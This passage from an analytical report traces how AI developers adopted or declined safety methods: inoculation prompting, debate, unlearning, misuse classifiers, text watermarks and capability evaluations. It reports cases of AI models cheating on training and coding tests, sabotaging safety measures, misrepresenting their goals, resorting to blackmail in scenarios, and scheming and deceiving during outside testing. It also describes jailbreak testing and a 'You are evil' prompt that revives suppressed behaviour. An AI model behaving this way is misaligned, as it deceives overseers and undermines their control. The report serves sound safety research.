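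The method needs no new software and hardly any computing power. Developers can choose an instruction by quickly testing candidates before training, since those that most reliably produce the bad behaviour generally work best. The correlation between the two was 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. But the wording can matter a lot. When they trained a model on conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right, telling it to "behave" as if the user were correct made it less likely to flatter users who were wrong. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

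Two groups published the method in October 2025. The paper by Wichers and colleagues has eleven authors, including two Anthropic employees and two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues published theirs as *Inoculation Prompting*. The groups coordinated their releases and adopted the name that Tan's group had proposed, according to *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing the papers. The post credits the idea to the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In early 2025, they found that training a model to write insecure code didn't have this effect if the prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

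Anthropic was using the method before either paper appeared. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic says it has applied inoculation prompting to "a significant subset" of its coding exercises since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It released those models in May 2025, about five months before the papers. Anthropic was also already using the method in reinforcement learning, which Wichers and colleagues had left for future work. They had tested it only in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates examples.

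Anthropic had a strong reason to adopt inoculation prompting, because it protects capability training as well as safety. ARI summarises an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on real training exercises, then tried to sabotage safety measures and repeatedly misrepresented its goals. Repairing every exercise that a model can cheat on is slow and never complete. Inoculation prompting lets a developer keep training on imperfect exercises while reducing the chance that cheating will spread into other bad behaviour.

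The system card also gives cheating rates, but they are weak evidence of how well the method works. Opus 4.5 cheated on none of the coding tasks that Anthropic had selected because earlier models cheated on them, compared with 14% for Opus 4.1. On tasks with no honest solution, Opus 4.5 still cheated 55% of the time. Opus 4.1 came after Opus 4, so Anthropic was presumably using inoculation prompting on both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. If so, something else must explain the difference between them. The rates also don't measure whether the method prevents cheating from spreading, which is the purpose Anthropic recommends it for.

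Anthropic kept using the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites the company's risk reports, which say Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure in Claude Mythos Preview. The move to a backup role might mean that Anthropic has found something better or has fewer exercises to worry about. No other developer has been confirmed to use the method in production.

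The method also has a serious weakness, because the bad behaviour stays in the model and a user can bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated against emergent misalignment behaved normally by default, but that the prompt "You are evil" fairly easily made it misbehave. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, in a variant of the method, prompts that merely resembled the training instruction also triggered bad behaviour. The training can also weaken behaviour the developer wants. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* attributes this to the model tying everything it learns to the fixed instruction, and finds that varying the instruction's wording helps.

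Africa (one of Tan's co-authors) and Holmes propose a repair. They replace the English instruction with an invented word that no user can type, and delete the word from the model's vocabulary before release. In tests on three models, typing the original English instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after a refined form of ordinary inoculation. With the repair, it did so at most 8% of the time. The repair needs about a thousand pairs of example answers and adds about 20 kilobytes to the model during training. But it failed against flattery and harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. In two of the three, anyone with access to the model's internal weights could recover part of the bad behaviour. The repair dates from November 2026, so it is too recent for a lack of adoption to be meaningful.

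Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting, though the method was incomplete, because it took almost no extra effort and reduced a problem the company already had. Anthropic's users might still be able to bring the behaviour back, although the company has other safeguards that the small experimental models lacked. A forecaster who recorded only the adoption would miss both the reasons for it and this remaining risk.

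### Two methods with no confirmed product

Weak-to-strong generalisation is meant for a future in which people are less capable than the models they supervise. Researchers use a weaker model in place of the people to label examples, often wrongly, then train a stronger model on those labels, hoping it will outperform the weaker one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the idea in December 2023. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model as weak as GPT-2 could reach roughly the level of GPT-3.5. But the method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. OpenAI disbanded the team behind it five months after publication, and no developer has confirmed using the method to train a released model.

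Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. One widely used method, published in March 2024 by the Center for AI Safety with Scale AI and academic researchers, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects while leaving its processing of ordinary text roughly unchanged. This takes far less computing power than training a new model on filtered data. But the Frontier Model Forum places unlearning among "exploratory methods" and warns that a small amount of further training may restore the lost knowledge and that a model may infer it from related facts. It adds that developers rely more on safeguards they can apply after release, such as classifiers that screen for misuse.

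### Debate

Debate has the longest history of the three unused methods. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, a person judges which made the better case, and the developer rewards the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the model learns to argue honestly. A judge could then supervise a model on questions that the judge couldn't answer alone.

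Irving and colleagues supported this with a comparison from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class called NP by checking a short proof. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes extremely long. The debaters explore the calculation, and the judge checks only the point on which they finally disagree.

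The 2018 paper also included a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two AI players chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Nobody knew whether the improvement would carry over to arguments in ordinary language.

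In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle they had found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake nobody can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step to attack. If the argument has 1,000 steps and only one is false, picking a step at random for the judge to check has a 0.1% chance of exposing the mistake. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need one.

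Later experiments on debate gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had too little time to read. Khan and colleagues got better results in 2024 with stronger AI debaters that could read a story the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using weaker models as judges. Debate again helped when the debaters could read something that the judge couldn't. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

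Most of these studies tested whether debate helps a judge. To use debate in production, a developer would also have to train a large model on the judges' verdicts and show that the model became more honest, not just more persuasive. Debate would also require a lot more text and judging time. In RLHF, a judge might compare two 500-word answers. A three-round debate in which each side writes 300 words per round would add 1,800 words and nearly triple the reading.

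OpenAI came closer to using a simpler technique related to debate. In June 2024 it described CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in another model's code to help the people who rate that code. OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate such models into its RLHF work, though this was a statement of plans. Like debate, the technique uses an AI to help a judge notice mistakes, but it does not involve a contest between two trained opponents. Whether it counts as partial adoption of debate is a matter of judgement.

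Researchers are still working on debate. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute, where in 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a new form of debate designed to get around the problem of hidden mistakes. They also outlined how a developer could use debate in a safety case, but the outline depends on solving several open research problems. More than eight years after the first paper, no developer has confirmed training a released model with debate.

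### The eight methods compared

In the table, "unknown" means that no public document from a developer settles the matter. The costs come from researchers' or developers' reports, except those for debate, which are inferred from how the method works.

| Method | Published | Authors at the first adopter? | First released model | Lag (months) | Other developers | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
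| RLHF | June 2017 | Yes (OpenAI) | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 | All major developers | Under 2% of GPT-3's training compute; small losses on some tests |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Yes (Anthropic) | Claude, March 2023 | 3 | Unknown | Harsh or preachy answers if overdone |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | Yes (OpenAI) | o1, December 2024 | 0 | Unknown | No loss of usefulness reported |
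| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Some (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 2025 | −5 | Unknown | Small losses on some tasks |
| Filtering of training data | August 2025 (controlled studies) | No | GPT-4o, May 2024 | −15 | Unknown | Under 1% of training compute; loss of some useful knowledge |
| Debate | May 2018 | No known adopter; authors at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | More text and judging time |
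| Weak-to-strong generalisation | December 2023 | No known adopter; authors at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unlearning | March 2024 | No known adopter; authors mostly outside frontier developers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Easy to reverse; may damage related knowledge |

### Why some methods reached products

Having an author inside the company can't explain why RLHF became universal and debate didn't reach a product. Christiano and Amodei worked on both, less than a year apart, and OpenAI had every opportunity to use either. For four of the five adopted methods, the first adopter employed at least some of the authors, but OpenAI staff also invented debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, neither of which is among the five.

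Authorship seems to affect which company goes first and how long the lag appears. A company's researchers know its training software and can try an idea the same week. But companies often publish a method after they have decided to use it, which makes the lag look shorter than the time from idea to product. The lags of 0 and −5 months are examples. They are a very poor guide for a university group whose paper is the first any developer hears of the idea. Such a group may do better to work with a company's staff from the start, as most of Wichers's co-authors did.

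It's harder to say whether a method spreads to competitors. RLHF did, helped by people who changed jobs. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which used RLHF from the beginning. Public documents don't establish that a second developer has used any of the other four adopted methods, even though most of these methods have been public for over a year. Some developers may be using them without saying so. Each company may also prefer its own approach to the same problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they teach models written rules in different ways.

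None of the adopted methods required more than a small fraction of a model's training budget. But unlearning and training a model on a weaker model's labels are also cheap, so low cost alone isn't enough for a method to be adopted. The sample contains no expensive method that clearly worked, so it can't show whether developers would pay for one, which would be the real test of Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's pessimism.

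Gains in usefulness best explain why developers adopted RLHF. Deliberative alignment also reduced needless refusals, constitutional AI saved human labour, and inoculation prompting let Anthropic keep using imperfect training exercises. Filtering is the exception, because it is meant to make a model know less. OpenAI adopted it anyway, perhaps because the expense was tiny and because governments and the public easily understand the danger of biological weapons. The second reason would fit Redwood Research's view that outside pressure favours measures that outsiders can understand.

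The simplest explanation for the three unused methods is that they weren't ready. Each had a flaw that its supporters acknowledged. Debate could leave mistakes hidden, weak-to-strong generalisation gave poor results on human preferences, and unlearning was easy to reverse. If so, few of these cases are implementation failures, and the record is weak evidence of how likely developers are to adopt a good method.

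Whether a technique is ready to use depends partly on how much work developers put into it. RLHF wasn't ready for language models in 2017. OpenAI spent years getting it ready, and had good reason to, because RLHF promised a better product at every stage. Debate would be most useful when people can no longer judge a model's answers, and until then developers can often use simpler checks, such as running a program to see if it works. Developers therefore had less reason to spend years on debate, which may be partly why it stayed unready.

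Developers also don't require every method to be equally ready. Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting although changing one word could spoil it. That flaw matters less in a method that takes an afternoon to try and can't do much harm if it fails. A developer would presumably want far better evidence before adopting a method that takes a lot of effort, such as debate. The effects of effort, usefulness and readiness on adoption therefore depend on one another, and eight cases are too few to separate them.

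### Methods that companies tried and dropped

Companies rarely announce that they tried a method and gave it up, but Kutasov and colleagues describe one such case at Anthropic. To stop its models from resorting to blackmail, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to its own tests, in which the model could reach a goal by unethical means, and trained models to behave well in them. It used this data in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike the training scenarios.

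Anthropic had found a better replacement, which was training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. In experiments, this worked as well as the old scenarios on the same tests, used about a twenty-eighth of the data, and improved behaviour more broadly. Dropping the old scenarios was therefore probably good for safety. But an outsider who knew only that Anthropic had used a safety method in two models and then stopped might well have recorded an implementation failure. Anthropic explained the change in May 2026, more than seven months after it released Sonnet 4.5.

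Companies can also be slow to disclose methods that they keep using. Anthropic released its first models trained with inoculation prompting in May 2025 and described that use in a system card six months later. Anyone compiling this record in the summer of 2025 would have had no reason to include the method. Likewise, a developer marked "unknown" for a method in the table could already be using it.

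Unpublished results also distort any adoption rate calculated from published methods. If a company tries 20 safety methods in a year, puts four into products, and publishes papers on those four and two of the failures, an outsider would calculate an adoption rate of 67%, when the actual rate is 20%. The calculated rate would be too low if the company instead used several methods that it never published. Only the company could tell which case is closer to the truth.

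## Case histories: misuse classifiers and text watermarking

Developers can also add safeguards around a trained model. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content and can require a lot of computing power. Google and OpenAI each developed a text watermark that lets software identify text as AI-generated. Google's watermark needs very little computing power, and Google put it into a product in 2024. OpenAI held its own back and announced a text watermark only in October 2026, after EU law required one.

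### How constitutional classifiers work

A classifier's "constitution" is a list of written rules that divides a subject into permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons in which a model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

The researchers give these rules to a model without safety training, which writes large numbers of questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. They translate and reword the examples to add variety, and have a model generate imitations of known jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers on the results, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer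 is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to defeat it with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to almost any dangerous question in a subject. They invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

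But the prototype was too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts. The model refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The human test used the prototype, not this later version with its lower refusal rate and computing overhead.

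The 0.38-point figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it reflects only about 19 additional refusals. It also depends on how much the rules forbid. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons from the human test, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the increase affects chemists and students more than the average user.

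### From the first version to a cheaper one

Anthropic apparently first used the classifiers in production with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about four months after the paper, because its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards above a certain threshold. They have remained in use, including on Fable 5.1. This is useful evidence because a classifier needs computing power for every answer, whereas the adopted training methods in the previous section each took only a small part of a training budget. At the overhead measured in 2025, a company that spends $100 million a year running a model would need another $23.7 million. The amount Anthropic actually paid is not public.

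Anthropic's researchers have described this overhead quite differently. Sharma and colleagues (2025) considered it compatible with practical deployment. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), several of whom also co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. Researchers have some reason to present a new technique's overhead as low and later to present its predecessor's as high, so a forecaster should be a little wary of both descriptions.

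Cunningham and colleagues first made the safeguard more reliable by replacing its two separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question. Paid testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier used about 50% more computing power. To reduce this, the researchers had a small model check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger model. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4.

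They saved still more with linear probes, very simple classifiers that check for signs of harmful content in calculations the main model already performs. In the final system, a probe checks everything and sends suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system costs over 40 times less than the single large classifier, which cost 1.5 times as much as the original pair, so the new system costs about 27 times less than the original pair. If the original pair added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new system would add roughly 1%. This estimate is rough because the researchers used different models at different stages.

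The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38%, in a shadow deployment, where the classifier judges real conversations but doesn't block them. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got highly detailed answers to all eight target questions. But expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort. A shadow deployment counts only as trial use, so the paper doesn't establish which version protects Anthropic's released models.

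Anthropic thus seems to have adopted the safeguard before reducing its inference overhead. A forecast that assumed the 23.7% overhead was permanent would have been too pessimistic. Using the safeguard in production gave Anthropic a strong reason to reduce it, much as commercial use gave OpenAI a reason to improve RLHF.

Google has worked on similar detectors for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses using probes as a first check before a classifier that needs more compute, and cites earlier work on this by Cunningham and others. This indicates that a second developer has at least tried the technique, and suggests that published results help it spread. The Frontier Model Forum has said that developers rely on classifiers to screen for misuse, which suggests that the general approach is common among its members but doesn't show which companies use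 classifiers as strict as Anthropic's, or for which dangers.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate and then choosing partly at random. Anthropic's watermark replaces this randomness with a calculation based on a secret key and the preceding few words, according to Mynavi News' *Claude「不可視のウオーターマーク」に利用者反発、解約報告も* (2026). The text looks ordinary to a reader, but software with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

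Suppose the key labels each candidate word a "hit" or a "miss", as if by tossing a coin. In ordinary text, about half the words will be hits. The watermark shifts the choice towards hits wherever several words would do equally well, raising the share to 60%. In a passage with 400 such choices, ordinary text would contain about 200 hits and watermarked text about 240. Ordinary text would reach 240 by chance only about once in 30,000 passages, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. With only 25 choices, watermarked text would contain about 15 hits, which ordinary text reaches about one time in five.

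Short passages are therefore hard to judge, as is text on subjects such as mathematics, where there is often only one right way to continue. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports that when OpenAI set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector recognised about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token ones in some tests. Even with a 1% error rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

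A watermark also can't show who did the intellectual work. If someone writes an article in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses all the English words, so the translation carries the watermark even though a person wrote the original.

### Google's trial and OpenAI's decision to wait

Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024) that Google was extending SynthID, its watermarking system, to text from the Gemini app and website. Sumanth Dathathri, Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues published the method in *Nature* that October, after Google had begun using it. Google believed its deployment was the first large-scale use of a text watermark.

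The *Nature* paper includes a trial with about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers judged quality by whether users gave a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. SynthID has one mode that gives up a little quality to make the watermark easier to detect, and another that preserves quality. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the trial suggested that the quality-preserving mode didn't make responses worse, and the watermark needed very little additional computing power.

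The trial is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark, but it can't show how they would react if they knew about it. A student might rate a watermarked essay highly and still switch to another chatbot after learning that a teacher could detect the watermark.

OpenAI was worried about this second kind of reaction. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Nearly a third of ChatGPT users in an internal survey said such a detector would put them off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). TechSpot reports that 30% would use ChatGPT less often, and says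 this was probably the main reason for the delay.

In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the newspaper's account quoted in Willison (2024). This is compatible with the first survey's result, because the first survey asked ChatGPT users, from whom OpenAI earns money, while the second included people who may only read what ChatGPT writes. The 30% shouldn't be read as an expected loss of customers, because people often don't do what they say they would do in a survey, and using ChatGPT less often isn't the same as leaving it.

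OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. A spokesperson called the method "technically promising" but said it had important risks and that OpenAI was looking into alternatives. The spokesperson also mentioned the likely effect on the ecosystem beyond OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* reports that some employees worried detection would stigmatise people who use AI to write in English as a second language.

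These concerns are reasonable, and OpenAI may have held them sincerely while also worrying about losing users. But Gemini also has users who write in a second language, so Google faced much the same risk and watermarked text anyway. OpenAI was also willing to mark other kinds of content. It says it added signed records of origin to images, starting with those from DALL·E 3, and Mynavi News reports that it later adopted Google's SynthID for images and then audio. Its reluctance was therefore specific to text. This may be because people more often present AI-written text as their own work and so have more to lose if others can detect it.

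### The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from launch, while older systems have until 2 December 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that amendments effective 27 July postponed several other parts of the Act but kept the August start date for this duty.

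The Act requires a result but leaves companies some choice of technique. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes a voluntary code with detailed measures. Companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the law, but they can choose another approach. A study for the European Commission (2026) compared ways of marking text on criteria including how reliably they identify AI text and how easily outsiders can check the result. It called the existing techniques promising.

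In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic attributes its watermark directly to the law. The company is adding the watermark to models launched since 2 August, and Mynavi News reports that it applies worldwide and that older models will follow. Hardwareluxx's *Claudes Wasserzeichen* says Anthropic's method builds on SynthID's text watermark, which Google made freely available in 2024. Anthropic announced its own version almost two years after Google's release, and the immediate reason was a legal deadline.

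Some Claude users reacted as OpenAI had feared. Dozens of people said on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Business Insider interviewed four of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). One, who works in public policy, had cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that the watermark would remain on his own writing after Claude had only translated it or checked the spelling, and he was moving his programming work to Cursor and Grok 4.6. Exame's *Claude enfrenta onda de cancelamentos após criar marca invisível* (2026) adds that a developer feared the watermark could conflict with clauses on AI use in clients' contracts.

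Anthropic told reporters that it hadn't seen a statistically significant rise in cancellations (Shah, 2026, *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions*). A few dozen posts are very few for a company that had 300,000 business customers a year earlier. The early reaction therefore looks much milder than OpenAI's survey suggested. But the claim is Anthropic's own and covers only the first days, when few models carried the watermark. Detection tools weren't publicly available either, so hardly anyone could have been accused because of it. Users may react more strongly once teachers and clients can check texts themselves.

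The law also changed OpenAI's announced plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, presents a text watermark as a response to the Act. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* reports that the company will turn the watermark on by default only for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on elsewhere. OpenAI is limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations at first.

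OpenAI said the watermark would reach EU users within weeks. A month later, Timewell (2026), a company that tracks these systems, couldn't confirm that it had. The announcement alone would not count as production use, but reaching every eligible user in the EU would. Even then, the watermark would not be standard practice, because the technique is meant for all AI-generated text.

Google had been watermarking text from the Gemini app and website for more than two years before the duty began, so the duty can't explain why Google started. The company may have expected such a law, since the EU was already preparing the AI Act. No public evidence shows whether the duty has since led Google to extend the watermark to more products.

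### Cost, liability, user reaction and law

The table compares the decisions. "Burden on users" means the drawback that users are most likely to care about.

| Decision | Added computing power | Burden on users | EU marking duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% in tests | Refusals of harmless requests | Unrelated | Production use |
| Google: text watermark, 2024 | Very small | Others may detect AI use | Not yet in force | Used in Gemini |
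| OpenAI: text watermark, 2023–2025 | Unknown | Others may detect AI use | Not yet in force | Held back |
| Anthropic: text watermark, 2026 | Unknown | Others may detect AI use | In force | Worldwide on new models |
| OpenAI: text watermark, 2026 | No loss of speed reported | Others may detect AI use | In force | Announced as default in the EU only |

A forecaster who looked only at compute would have wrongly ranked the watermark as more likely to be adopted than the classifiers. Anthropic adopted classifiers, which had the larger known compute overhead, while OpenAI held back a text watermark, even though SynthID shows that watermarking can take very little compute. The possible loss of users probably mattered more for the watermark.

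User reaction fits the pattern better. A well-tuned classifier bothers very few people, and most of the people it rightly stops are not customers the company wants. A watermark affects everyone who would rather not reveal that they used AI, including many paying customers with legitimate reasons. Google had such users too, but it adopted the watermark anyway. Losing the same percentage of users might have mattered more to OpenAI, which depends heavily on ChatGPT, than to Google, which has large businesses apart from its chatbot.

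Liability could encourage developers to adopt misuse classifiers but discourage them from watermarking text. A classifier makes a model less likely to help someone build a weapon, which could expose its developer to lawsuits and a public scandal. A watermark mostly protects third parties such as teachers and readers, who have less reason to sue the developer if it is missing. It may also create legal trouble for customers whose contracts restrict the use of AI. This is an inference from who would be harmed, because none of the three companies has publicly cited its own liability as a reason for these decisions.

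We can't tell from these cases which factors led developers to adopt or reject a technique, because the cases differ in too many ways. The classifiers and the watermarks guard against different dangers, affect different users and mostly belong to different companies. Google and OpenAI are a closer comparison, but they differed in their business, their watermarking method and probably in how much they feared losing users. Any of these differences could explain their opposite decisions. The White House commitments of 2023, which included watermarking, can't explain them because both companies had signed.

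OpenAI's decisions are better evidence of the law's effect. The company had a working text watermark in about 2023 and announced one for its users three years later, two months after the legal duty began. Other things had changed by then, including the technology, and Anthropic had gone first. But OpenAI also plans to use a single watermark differently by region, turning it on by default where the law requires it and leaving it off elsewhere unless a customer asks for it. The quality of the technology can't explain that difference, so the law very probably does.

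Anthropic faced the same law and chose to watermark text worldwide. A legal duty in one region therefore doesn't determine what a company does in others, and a forecast of worldwide use would need a separate estimate for each company.

The law may also have worked partly by making users less likely to leave. If only one company watermarks its text, its customers have a reason to switch to a rival, but they gain much less by switching when every major provider in the EU has to watermark. If OpenAI's main worry was losing users to competitors that didn't watermark, then the law and user reaction are parts of the same explanation, and even many more cases might not show how much each contributed separately.

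## Case histories: evaluations, outside testing and inspection of a model's reasoning

Tests and inspections reduce risk only if their results lead a developer to delay a release, add a safeguard or repair the model, whereas the training methods and safeguards in the two previous sections directly change what a model does. This makes adoption harder to judge, because a developer can test every model it releases but too briefly to detect the danger.

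### How dangerous-capability evaluations spread

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a virus. Developers used such tests before anyone published a general case for them. ARC Evals, a small group that later became METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. OpenAI summarised the results in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023. ARC Evals found the model ineffective at these tasks, but it couldn't train the model further for them and didn't test the version that OpenAI released.

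Two months later, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training, release and security. By the measure used for training methods, the lag was −2 months. As with inoculation prompting, the paper came from people close to the companies already trying the method.

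The practice then spread through safety frameworks. Anthropic built its first framework around such tests in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published tests of its Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion, hacking and self-copying in March 2024. But in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies and found that only these three reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

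A year later, the differences were still large. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June. Its panel of seven experts gave OpenAI the highest grade for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The panel credited Meta with describing more fully how it identifies risks. It found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether the company's models can do AI research. It also urged Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish full safety frameworks.

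Frameworks probably helped the tests spread because a company that promises to act at a capability threshold needs a way to measure the capability. Capability tests are also easier to adopt than a measure with no commercial use, because they resemble work developers already do. A company that sells a coding agent, for example, already wants to know how well it handles long programming tasks, and many of the same skills matter for hacking.

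### What the same test can involve

Two developers can list the same test in their system cards after doing very different amounts of work. Suppose each promises extra safeguards for a model that can complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Developer V gives its testers two days with the version it plans to sell, which refuses many of the tasks, and they record 8%. Developer W gives its testers three weeks, better software tools and a version that doesn't refuse, and they record 31%. The models could be equally capable, and both developers can truthfully report a hacking evaluation, but only W learns that its model has passed the threshold.

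The time available to outside testers has varied a good deal. METR cautioned in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple tools. According to the passage of OpenAI's report quoted in *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for scheming in models, tested GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the text version. These tests could still affect later releases, such as the voice mode, but they came too late to delay the text version.

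OpenAI has since given outside testers more access. It says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some testers of biological and cyber dangers received models both with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the models' written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

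Whether a test result can change a release matters more than either time or access. The clearest case is Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards that its framework required, including the classifiers described in the previous section. Enough doubt triggered this requirement, even without proof that the model was dangerous. The rule is cautious, and it also makes a quick, inconclusive test more burdensome for the developer.

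Outside testers have also influenced what companies did. Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to a flaw that it had largely corrected in later versions, and it released one of those. To estimate what a malicious user could do with its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to train them to be as dangerous as possible, and it asked outsiders to review the procedure. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

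These cases all come from companies that chose to describe them, so they don't show how often a worrying result changes nothing. The Future of Life Institute's panel found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a release decision. The panel also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. A forecaster judging whether a new test will reduce risk should therefore estimate separately how likely a developer is to run the test and how likely it is to act on an alarming result.

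### Late and missing reports

Outsiders can judge a test only if the developer describes it, and in 2025 three leading developers released models without a report.

| Model | Release | First report | Delay | Explanation from the company or an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | – | The model wasn't at the frontier |
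| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

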